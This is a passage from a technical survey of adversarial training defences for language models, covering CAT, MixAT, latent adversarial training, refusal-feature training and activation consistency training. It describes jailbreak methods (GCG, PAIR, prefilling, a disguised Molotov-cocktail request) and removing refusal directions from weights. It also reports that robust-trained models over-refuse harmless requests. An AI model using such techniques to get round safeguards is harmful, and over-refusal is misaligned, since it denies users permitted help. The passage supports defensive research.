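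Later attacks also used mixtures. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) treats the weights as probabilities and updates them by multiplication, so they cannot become negative. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) addresses another problem with rounding to tokens, which is that the model may tokenise the text of the chosen tokens differently when someone types it in. The attack therefore converts its tokens to text and tokenises that text again.

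### Continuous adversarial training

A developer who only wants to train the model can skip the rounding. Xhonneux and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and paired each request $x$ with a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe one $y$. The safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that." One round of CAT goes as follows:

1. Run ten steps of PGD to find a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer more likely, keeping each token's part of $\delta$ within the budget.
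2. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the model's weights to lower the training loss below.
3. Repeat with new examples and fresh perturbations.

Writing $x+\delta$ for the perturbed embeddings, the training loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u).$$

The first term is the "toward" loss, which falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. The second is the "away" loss, which falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. To keep the model useful, the last term uses ordinary conversations with requests $x_u$ and good answers $y_u$, seven for every harmful request.

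The away loss has to be restrained because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. In early experiments it tended to dominate the other losses, and models in which it fell very low stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs for the toward and away losses, below which training does little to reduce them further.

They also proposed a variant called CAPO that needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the safe answer relative to the original model, subtracts the same measure for the harmful answer, and trains the model towards a fixed difference. The loss penalises overshooting this target as much as falling short of it, which helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

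CAT and CAPO used much less compute than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG's text attacks. R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to update one attack, while CAT needs 20. The full training runs took about 166 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. On one A100 GPU, a single update to Mistral-7B's weights took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues then attacked the trained models with text. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves jailbreak prompts, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in light of the target's replies. Attack success rates before and after CAT, on 40 harmful requests, were:

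| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

This was notable in 2024 because CAT had trained on none of these attacks and its search sets contained almost no real prompts. A control experiment showed that the perturbations mattered. Training Gemma-2B with CAPO's loss but no perturbations reduced GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 62.5 points when training included perturbations from a single gradient step.

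However, CAT protected better against GCG and AutoDAN than against PAIR, which still broke Mistral-7B on most requests. Phi-3-Mini also answered only 65% of simple harmless requests such as "Tell me a story", down from 97.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models had partly learned to react to phrasing. The models refused commands worded like the training data, harmful or not, but accepted some of the same requests when they began with "Could you please".

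Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace such failures to the choice of training prompts. CAT protects a small region around each prompt, and the same request in the past tense or another language can lie outside all of these regions. One possible response is to allow larger perturbations, and in their experiments they dropped the bound $\varepsilon$ entirely and limited the adversary only by its number of steps. Another is to choose training prompts whose regions cover more of these variants.

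### Placing the perturbations around real attacks

*MixAT* (2025) takes the second approach. By default, it replaces the harmful requests in half of the training batches with paraphrases that each use one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the adversary then perturbs the paraphrases' embeddings. In the other half, it perturbs the embeddings of the plain requests.

The paper scores models by the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds. This is stricter than an average because different attacks tend to succeed on different requests:

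| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| CAT, retrained with public code | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Paraphrases without perturbations | 77.5% | 70% | 85% |
| MixAT | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 7.5% | 15% | 5% |

The results for single attacks help explain why the combination works. On Zephyr-7B, each kind of training was weaker against the attack that the other handled better. Training on paraphrases alone cut the success rate of paraphrase attacks to 2.5% but left GCG at 55%, while CAT left GCG at 12.5% and paraphrase attacks at 25%. Using both kinds in separate batches, without perturbing the paraphrases, reduced the combined score to 22.5% on Zephyr-7B and 37.5% on Llama-3-8B. Perturbing the paraphrases lowered it further, to 15% and 25%.

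Updating the perturbations during training also mattered. When the adversary instead prepared all its attacks in advance against the model before adversarial training, the combined attack success rate on Llama-3-8B doubled to 52.5%. Training Llama-3-8B with MixAT took 1 hour 40 minutes on one H200 GPU, but using GCG, a text attack, for a tenth of the examples raised this to almost 13 hours.

These models also refused many harmless requests. Llama-3-8B complied with 98% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest before adversarial training, 48% after CAT and 40% after MixAT. Zephyr-7B complied with 50% after CAT and 74% after MixAT. Some of the lower attack success may therefore come from models refusing more requests of all kinds.

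### A theory of why it works

CAT's construction does not guarantee protection against text attacks. Fu and Wang looked for an explanation in a much simpler setting, in-context linear regression. The "prompt" is a list of $N$ worked examples, each a vector $x_i$ with a label $y_i = w^\top x_i$, followed by a new vector whose label the model must predict. The hidden vector $w$ changes between prompts, so the model must infer it from the examples.

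Their model is a single layer of linear attention, without the softmax and feed-forward parts of a real transformer, and it has a trainable embedding matrix $W^E$. During training, the adversary perturbs the embedding of every worked example by up to $\varepsilon$. In the test, it perturbs the last $M$ examples themselves, before the model embeds them, by up to $\rho$ each. This stands in for an attack that adds a suffix to a prompt. Fu and Wang proved that the trained model's worst-case error is at most

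$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly $W^E$ stretches vectors in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. If $W^E$ stays the same, a larger training budget $\varepsilon$ makes this limit lower. That is their explanation of how perturbing embeddings can protect against changes to the input.

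The constant at the end matters because, in Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, a very large $\varepsilon$ with a fixed $W^E$ shrinks every prediction towards zero. Attacks then can't change the predictions much, but the predictions are useless, like the answers of a chatbot that refuses everything. The theorem also describes the solution of a substitute problem, whose loss is an upper bound on the real training loss, and it assumes a particular initialization of the weights.

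Fu and Wang extend their argument to text by analogy. A token can be written as a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, which a real embedding matrix also transforms linearly. Any two such vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so an adversary with $\rho = \sqrt{2}$ could swap any token for any other. But the proof assumes Gaussian inputs, which token vectors are not, and its attack spoils a numerical prediction instead of obtaining a particular harmful answer. The proof helps explain CAT's success but does not show that the same mechanism operates in a language model.

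The bound does suggest a change to CAT. Its fraction grows when the embedding matrix has very large singular values, which raise the numerator, or a very small one, which lowers the denominator. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the spread of these singular values and tested the resulting method, ER-CAT, on six models. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% with CAT to 15.6%, with little change in usefulness. On Vicuna-7B, attacks succeeded somewhat more often, but a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model 65% of the time, up from 37% with CAT. On Llama-3.1-8B, this preference rate fell from 46% to 30%, with no clear gain in robustness.

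It is unclear whether the penalty caused the improvements. ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, and a lower weight alone could make a model more useful and easier to attack. Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty fivefold on two models and found no consistent difference. They suspected that the optimiser was cancelling out the change.

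### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, left the embedding attack alone and changed how training uses its results. CAT averages the loss over all perturbed examples, so a few serious failures can disappear among many easy cases. Their method, WARDEN, gives example $i$, with loss $L_i$, the weight

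$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}.$$

With losses of 1, 1 and 3 and $\tau = 1$, the hardest example gets 79% of the weight instead of a third. A large $\tau$ brings back the plain average. WARDEN adjusts $\tau$ during training, either by learning it along with the model or by recomputing it at each step.

WARDEN helped most where the original training had left many failures. For Mistral-7B trained with CAPO, it cut the average success rate across four kinds of attack from 44% to 21%. For the same model trained with CAT, the rate fell from 10% to just under 6%. For Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, one version of WARDEN cut the rate from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. The other version cut the rate to 4.5% and kept the model about as useful as before.

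The four kinds of attack were direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They did not include PAIR or persuasive paraphrases, against which CAT had done worst. Reweighting can make better use of the failures the embedding search finds, but it does not widen the search.

### A test on prompt injection

All of these experiments concern jailbreaks, in which the user asks for something harmful. Chen and colleagues tested embedding perturbations against prompt injection in October 2026, as part of the SecPO project. They started from a training method that uses ordinary text injections from fixed templates. They kept its loss function, DPO, which here teaches the model to prefer an answer that carries out the user's task over one that follows the injection.

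To each injection they added ten trainable vectors, which started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". The adversary adjusted these for five or ten steps to make the rejected answer more likely, with no explicit budget, and the model then trained on the result. Chen and colleagues tried three positions for the vectors, which made six configurations of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

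| Position of the vectors | Steps | Injection success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| No vectors, text only | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Random gaps in the injection | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Random gaps in the injection | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
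| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the six did better than plain text training. More steps lowered the success rate at every position but also reduced ability, most severely when the vectors were placed between sentences.

The loss of ability is the clearest result. The security figures are less informative because they come from six fixed attack templates, which the text-only model already resisted almost perfectly. That model is Meta-SecAlign, the earlier defence that adaptive attacks usually broke. Training on freshly optimised text attacks, with the loss function unchanged, reduced the success rate of one such attack from 89.1% to 29.2%. Yet the resulting model's attack success rate on the fixed templates was 2.3%, slightly worse than the text-only model's and no better than that of the two best embedding configurations.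 The fixed templates therefore could not detect the most important improvement, and Chen and colleagues reported no adaptive attacks on the six embedding-trained models.

### Why jailbreaks and injections might differ

These results differ from the jailbreak results partly because the experiments were set up differently. CAT's jailbreak experiments mostly began with models that attacks broke easily, which left much room for improvement. CAT also makes small changes to the embedding of every token in a harmful request, while Chen and colleagues inserted free vectors into an injection. Chen and colleagues tested only one model with one loss function, so other settings might have worked better.

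Beyond that, the explanations are conjecture. One is that in jailbreak training, the right response to every perturbed prompt is the same short refusal, so a model can score well by refusing more often. A model that encounters an injection still has to read the document containing it and finish the user's task. It can't succeed by refusing, and learning to ignore parts of the input can damage its ability to read.

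Training on the free vectors may also have taught the model to resist the wrong kind of attack. In one of the project's training examples, the injection asks for an anagram of "fire" and the rejected answer gives "rife". An adversary that adjusts ten vectors to make this answer more likely might encode the word "rife" without making the instruction any more convincing. A model trained on such vectors could learn to disregard strange embeddings and remain just as vulnerable to persuasive text.

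The injections that still work against the strongest SecPO model use persuasive text. Those that Chen and colleagues examined often present the attacker's request as a necessary step in the user's own task. In the jailbreak experiments, CAT also gave less protection against fluent rewordings than against GCG's optimised suffixes. If embedding perturbations mainly prepare a model for strange input, they would help less against persuasive injections.

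## Perturbing hidden activations and training against the result

Latent adversarial training (LAT) lets an adversary change a model's hidden activations directly instead of through the input. A gibberish suffix and a persuasive story are very different texts, but both may succeed by making the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. An adversary with access to the activations could cause the same change without either text.

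As before, let $f$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt into hidden activations, and $g$ the part that finishes the computation. For prompts $x_i$ with good answers $y_i$, LAT solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This is the problem Mądry and colleagues studied, except that the adversary perturbs the latent state instead of the input. If $f$ only looks up embeddings, the adversary perturbs embeddings, as in CAT.

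*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) used the name "latent adversarial training" before Jermyn's post about the Surgeon, for a method of fine-tuning image classifiers. The paper found that classifiers trained to withstand perturbed images were still highly susceptible to small perturbations in their latent layers. Training against those latent perturbations also made the classifiers more robust to PGD attacks on the image.

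### Away from good answers or towards bad ones

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses the objective unchanged. Its adversary is untargeted, so it makes the good answer unlikely without aiming for any particular replacement. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues) instead uses a targeted adversary, which makes a specified bad answer likely.

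Untargeted and targeted adversaries can select different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation garbles the model's output, leaving a one-in-a-billion chance of a refusal and a 10% chance of the harmful answer. Another makes the model comply, with a 1% chance of a refusal and a 90% chance of the harmful answer. If the loss is the negative natural log of the probability, the loss on the refusal is 20.7 for the garbling perturbation and 4.6 for the complying one. An untargeted adversary maximizes this loss, so it selects the garbling perturbation. The loss on the harmful answer is 2.3 for the garbling perturbation and 0.1 for the complying one. A targeted adversary minimizes this loss, so it selects the complying perturbation.

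A targeted adversary no longer maximises the loss that training minimises, so in theory even a perfect one can miss a perturbation that does more damage to the good answer than the one it finds.

### One training step

For jailbreaks, the good answer $y$ is a refusal and the bad answer $\hat y$ complies with a harmful request. The adversary of Sheshadri and colleagues minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid f(x)+\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1-p_\theta(y \mid f(x)+\delta)\big),$$

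and the model then trains on the same expression with the two answers swapped:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid f(x)+\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1-p_\theta(\hat y \mid f(x)+\delta)\big).$$

The last term serves the same purpose as CAT's away loss. Unlike that loss, it can't fall below zero, so making an improbable answer even less probable barely reduces it.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own L2 budget, because several layers usually worked better than one. The adversary could change only the positions of the prompt, leaving those of the answer alone. They tuned the size of the budget for each experiment. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, give exact numbers for their own variant, which perturbs the same four layers and the embeddings. With their numbers,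 one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts, each with a good and a bad answer.
2. Freeze the weights and run 16 rounds of PGD to lower the adversary's loss, keeping the perturbations within a budget of 6.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the weights four times to lower the model's loss.

To preserve the model's usefulness, Sheshadri and colleagues added a loss on ordinary requests, computed without perturbations. For Llama-2-7B, this loss rewarded good answers from a set of ordinary conversations. For Llama-3-8B, it penalised departures from the original model's predictions, which generally preserved ability better.

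The search takes most of the computation because every round of PGD needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* estimates that eight rounds take about two-thirds of LAT's computation. In its experiments on text classifiers, searching on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed reduced computation per step by about 20%.

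### Why go deeper than the embeddings

The case for deeper perturbations rests on the hypothesis, argued by Casper and colleagues, that a network represents the features that matter for its answer more compactly and abstractly as the computation proceeds. For example, Redwood's model that fails when a long blockchain shows that the year is 2030 might have a layer that represents "it is 2030 or later" as a single direction. The adversary could then add that direction to the hidden state of an ordinary prompt without forging any blocks.

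Casper and colleagues concede in a footnote that "not all latent states are inducible by real inputs", and say that this relaxation gives LAT its potential to cover failures that developers have not identified. But training on a state that no real input can produce helps only if it also corrects a failure that some real prompt would trigger.

Experiments on depth give the hypothesis partial support. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trial, settling on layer 3 of 24 in one transformer and layer 4 of 32 in the other, which is early for abstract concepts. When Merzouk and colleagues confined the adversary to one layer of Qwen3-8B at a time, layers 8 to 16 worked best, and the embeddings and final layers did markedly worse. So perturbing layers beyond the embeddings seems to help somewhat, but moving to a deeper layer does not always improve results.

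### When the perturbation writes the answer

One reason why late layers may work badly is answer forcing: the perturbation writes the output itself, and its success reveals nothing about what the model was disposed to do. The effect is easiest to see at the last layer, where the score of each token is, leaving aside the final rescaling, the product of the residual stream $h_L$ with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the vectors for "Sure" and "Sorry", the model prefers "Sorry" by a margin of

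$$m = (w_b - w_a)\cdot h_L.$$

A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction of $w_a - w_b$ reduces this margin by $\varepsilon\,\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert$. Any budget above the threshold $m / \lVert w_a - w_b \rVert$ therefore turns "Sorry" into "Sure". The calculation is the same for any two tokens and any model, however strongly it was trained to refuse, so a successful attack shows only that the budget exceeded the threshold.

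Jermyn wanted to keep the Surgeon out of the last few layers for this reason. Sheshadri and colleagues included layer 30 of a 32-layer model, which nearly breaks this rule. They perturbed only prompt positions, but this only partly helps, because the last prompt position produces the first token of the answer.

A strong enough perturbation can dictate the output from the start of the network too. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, perturbed the vectors of the first $a$ tokens of a text, just after the embedding layer, and measured how long a continuation the attacker could fix word for word. In models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the maximum length in tokens followed

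$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{q\,a}{n},$$

where $q$ is the fraction of each vector's numbers that the attacker controls, and $n$ is the number of texts on which a single perturbation must work, each with its own target. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the model. It grew roughly in proportion to the length $d$ of the vectors, with $d/\kappa$ between about 16 and 25.

For a model with 70 million parameters, Fort found that changing one token's vector could determine about 24 output tokens. An attacker who could only swap tokens had to swap about eight to determine one output token, so controlling the vectors was nearly 200 times as powerful per position. Fort attributes this difference to the amount of information the attacker controls. A vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits, while a choice from 50,000 tokens holds about 16. Per bit controlled, the strength of the two attacks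 differed by at most a factor of about two. In some experiments with larger models and more perturbed positions, the attacker determined up to 1,000 output tokens.

At 24 tokens per position, an adversary that controls a 20-token prompt could dictate a 480-token answer. Fort's formula does not limit how far each number can move. LAT's budget sets such a limit, but choosing it is difficult. In Merzouk and colleagues' experiments, larger budgets lowered attack success further, but with clearly diminishing returns beyond 1, well below the 6 they used. The model may have learned little from larger perturbations because many of them forced the answer, though the experiment does not distinguish this from other explanations.

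Increasing $n$ in the formula may also restrain the adversary. If one perturbation had to produce 100 different harmful answers to 100 prompts, the adversary in this example could fix only about five tokens of each. It would do better to find something the cases share, such as whatever makes the model refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest universal perturbations for future work because they may better target the main mechanisms behind bad behaviour.

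### Attacks held out of training

Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT protects against kinds of attack not used in training. They compared it with ordinary adversarial training, and with random latent perturbations of the same size to see whether the adversary's search adds anything. They trained many models with each method, varying the budget and length of training, and compared the models that no other model beat on both ordinary accuracy and robustness.

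For images, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it with 18 held-out attacks. All the best trade-offs came from LAT. Its improvement in the area under the curve of best trade-offs was 68% greater than that of adversarial training on images with small pixel changes. Most of the models adversarially trained on those images were less robust to the held-out attacks than the original model.

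The advantage was much smaller on text, where the baseline perturbed embeddings instead of pixels. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on Redwood's injury data and tested it on the deceptive examples that Redwood's contractors had written. LAT's improvement in area was 1.1% greater than the baseline's, and LAT outperformed the baseline only among models that balanced ordinary accuracy and robustness fairly evenly.

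They also trained Llama-2-7B on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then on desirable text alone, to see which method best removed what it had learned from the undesirable text. On a dataset with clearly labelled harmful answers, LAT gave better trade-offs than embedding perturbations. On another dataset, all methods gave roughly the same trade-offs, probably because the preferred and rejected answers were too similar. They measured the probability the model assigned to undesirable text, but did not try to jailbreak the model.

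The models had not been trained on these attacks, but Casper and colleagues may have used the attacks to choose which layer to perturb. They chose it by looking for high performance both on ordinary inputs and under attack. If they measured robustness with the same attacks as in the final results, some of LAT's lead reflects this choice. They also found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than adversarial training.

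### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against six kinds of jailbreak. Besides direct requests, PAIR and GCG, they used prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer; AutoPrompt, an older gradient-guided token search; and a many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers and adds a GCG suffix. For Llama-3-8B, the attack success rates and the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, were:

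| Training | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% | – |
| Refusal training | 0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% | 1 |
| With embedding and latent perturbations | 0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 61.3% | 9 |

On Llama-2-7B, the text-based method R2D2 required 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while LAT required nine times as many. That is a more than 700-fold difference, though the difference in GPU-hours was about 36-fold. LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and ability. On Llama-3-8B, LAT lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 percentage points and made almost no difference to how often the model complied with harmless requests.

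The hidden layers' contribution is less clear, because the bottom row of the table combines LAT with embedding perturbations and the Llama-3-8B experiments included no model with embedding perturbations alone. The Llama-2-7B experiments did include one. With the same compute, embedding perturbations alone reduced PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%, which left little for the latent adversary to improve. LAT still gave the best average robustness.

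Measured attack success also depends heavily on the judge. The table uses an automatic grader designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. PAIR succeeded on 8.9% of requests to the original Llama-3-8B according to this grader and 54% according to HarmBench's, although the ranking of the methods stayed similar.

Llama-3-8B kept more of its ability when trained against an untargeted adversary, which only made refusals unlikely, than against a targeted one. With the untargeted adversary, it was about as robust to most attacks, or slightly less so, but much less robust to prefilling and GCG. Those two attacks push directly towards a particular harmful answer, as the targeted adversary does, which may be why targeting helped against them.

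Sheshadri and colleagues also found jailbreaks by hand. In one, they posed as a student who had heard about Molotov cocktails in a history class, and asked about their history, then how people make them. As with CAT, fluent text that puts a harmful request in an innocent context could still jailbreak the model.

### How much of the gain is refusal

Merzouk and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with targeted LAT and gave it 1,000 harmless requests chosen because they look harmful. The original model refused 53% of them and the LAT model refused 99%. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that Llama-3-8B trained with LAT complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but GPT-4 had written those requests to resemble harmful ones in style. They may have been easier to recognise as harmless, and the models and training runs also differed. On Qwen3-8B at least, much of the protection came from refusing any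 request that looked suspicious.

Their own variant of LAT trains the model to disagree with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while the adversary pushes it to agree. The training uses no harmful requests. On Qwen3-8B, it brought attack success rates close to zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak, but the model also refused 66% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. On Mistral-7B, after a shorter run without further tuning, GCG's success rate fell from 78% to 3%, but PAIR's fell only from 73% to 25%.

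In their control experiments, training the model to agree with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones also eventually lowered attack success, as did shuffling the labels or using traits unrelated to safety. All these variants severely damaged the model's general ability. Latent perturbations can therefore reduce jailbreaks without teaching a model anything about harm, so attack success should be considered alongside tests of general ability and unnecessary refusals.

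*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses LAT as a baseline for a new defence, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden activations while the model runs. The experiments covered four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and thirteen attacks. LAT made all four models safer and reached higher peak safety than the new defence on three of them, but developers could not adjust LAT's balance between safety and usefulness after training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new defence matched LAT's safety and preserved markedly more usefulness, although LAT had trained on more data.

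### Keeping the adversary near real activations

Several researchers have tried to keep the adversary from producing activations unlike any that text produces. Casper and colleagues clipped all perturbed activations to the same range, from the lowest to the highest unperturbed value in the current batch. An activation that normally stays small can therefore still grow as large as the largest one in the batch. The adversary can also create unusual combinations, such as raising one activation while lowering another when the two always rise and fall together on real text.

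A different approach is to change how the budget measures distance, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that adjusts for the spread of each activation and saw no clear difference. In an experiment on making Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the whole space so that directions with little natural variation received a smaller budget. The model forgot less thoroughly but kept more of its general ability. They also changed which weights training could update, so the rescaling may not be the cause.

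### Removing the refusal feature

Real jailbreaks offer more specific guidance. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, built on a discovery by Andy Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. To find this refusal feature at a given layer, they average the activations at the last token of 500 harmful requests and subtract the average for 500 harmless ones. If $\hat r$ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, they remove the feature from a state $h$ with

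$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h + \bar r.$$

The middle term subtracts the component of $h$ along $\hat r$, and $\bar r$ adds back the average component found in harmless requests. A harmful request's activation then matches the harmless average in this direction and is unchanged in all others. Setting the component to zero had damaged performance in early tests.

Yu and colleagues next examined successful jailbreaks that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates produced against three models. For each method, they measured the average shift in activations from the plain harmful request to its jailbreak version. Except in the earliest layers, the shifts pointed away from the refusal feature far more consistently than expected by chance. When they restored the feature to its usual level for harmful requests while the model processed a jailbreak, all four methods largely stopped working.

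That last test is not conclusive, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests. Restoring it might therefore stop a jailbreak that had worked in some other way. The direction of the shifts is better evidence that jailbreaks suppress the refusal feature, though a shift closely aligned with the refusal direction can still have sizable components in other directions.

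In training, Yu and colleagues recompute the feature for every batch from fresh samples, remove it from the harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. The perturbation is computed from a formula, so the method doesn't need PGD. It made all three models more robust against a range of attacks, with much less computation than earlier adversarial training. But the adversary is far narrower than LAT's, because it makes only one kind of change, which real attacks are known to cause. Answer forcing is less of a concern, because the perturbation depends only on averages over many requests and can't encode the answer to any one of them.

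LAT changes how a model represents refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B with Casper and colleagues' untargeted method at layer 4. They then compared activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and broke the differences down into independent directions. The top two directions explained about 74% of the variation after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training with embedding perturbations. The researchers had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions.

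This concentration made the refusal direction a better target. Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction and made 520 harmful requests. The LAT model refused 16.9% of them, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The LAT model's rate is within the margin of error of the original's, but not of the embedding-trained model's. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective against the other two models. However, the LAT model was more robust than the others when the direction came from another model.

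These results show that training against perturbations at one layer does not necessarily protect against a different, simpler perturbation of the hidden activations. Removing a direction requires access to the weights, so the results do not show that the LAT model is easier to jailbreak with text. The study tested only one model and did not test the targeted, four-layer version of LAT.

### Training on the activations of real attacks

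Activation consistency training (ACT) dispenses with the latent adversary and takes its perturbed states from actual prompts. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, start from pairs of prompts: a clean one, such as a plain harmful request, and a wrapped one that disguises the same request as a jailbreak. The model learns to process the wrapped prompt as the original model processes the clean one. The loss is

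$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{wrapped}})[\ell,t]-h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h[\ell,t]$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, $\theta$ are the weights in training and $\theta_0$ the original weights. The sum covers every layer but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. These are usually about six formatting tokens that close the user's message and open the model's turn, so the loss acts just before the model starts to reason.

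ACT never trains on unreachable states, since every state it uses comes from a prompt. But it brings back the search over inputs, because someone has to write or generate the attacks first. It also works only if the original model handles the clean prompt properly. If the model would comply with a plain harmful request, ACT trains it to comply with the disguised version too.

Shah and colleagues tested ACT on five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They compared it with training on outputs, which teaches the model to reproduce its original reasoning and answer to the clean prompt. Each model trained on only about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 ordinary instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attacker broke the undefended models almost every time, but ACT reduced its success to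 near zero on three of the five. Training on outputs protected less reliably.

Results on prompt injection were weaker. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 37.0% of cases against ACT and 57.4% against output training. Fixed attack templates from one benchmark succeeded more often against ACT (29.6%) than against output training (4.4%). Neither method withstood adaptive injections on Gemma-4-E4B. Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the defended model's gradients, such as GCG.

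Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's chain of thought with one in which the undefended model had decided to comply with a jailbreak. Models trained on outputs often complied too, while ACT models still refused. The average change that ACT had made to the activations also worked as a steering vector. Adding enough of it to the original Qwen3-8B made the model refuse almost all jailbreaks, but also about 21% of harmless prompts. Subtracting it from the ACT model made that model comply with most jailbreaks. Much of ACT's effect therefore lies along one direction, like the refusal feature, and anyone with the weights could remove that direction.

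All the language models in the LAT experiments above have fewer than 10 billion parameters. LAT needs access to hidden states and gradients, so outside researchers can't test it on the strongest proprietary models, whose weights are not public. Irpan and colleagues, who introduced ACT in 2025, tested it on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as on open Gemma models. They found it slightly less effective against jailbreaks than training on outputs. This research experiment does not establish that Google trained the public version of Gemini this way.

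## Whether any prompt can produce a perturbed state

Unlike activation consistency training, LAT trains on perturbed states without checking whether any prompt would produce them. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt would. They studied activation steering, in which a developer adds one fixed vector to the hidden activations at every token position. Their argument is also relevant to LAT because both methods add vectors to the residual stream.

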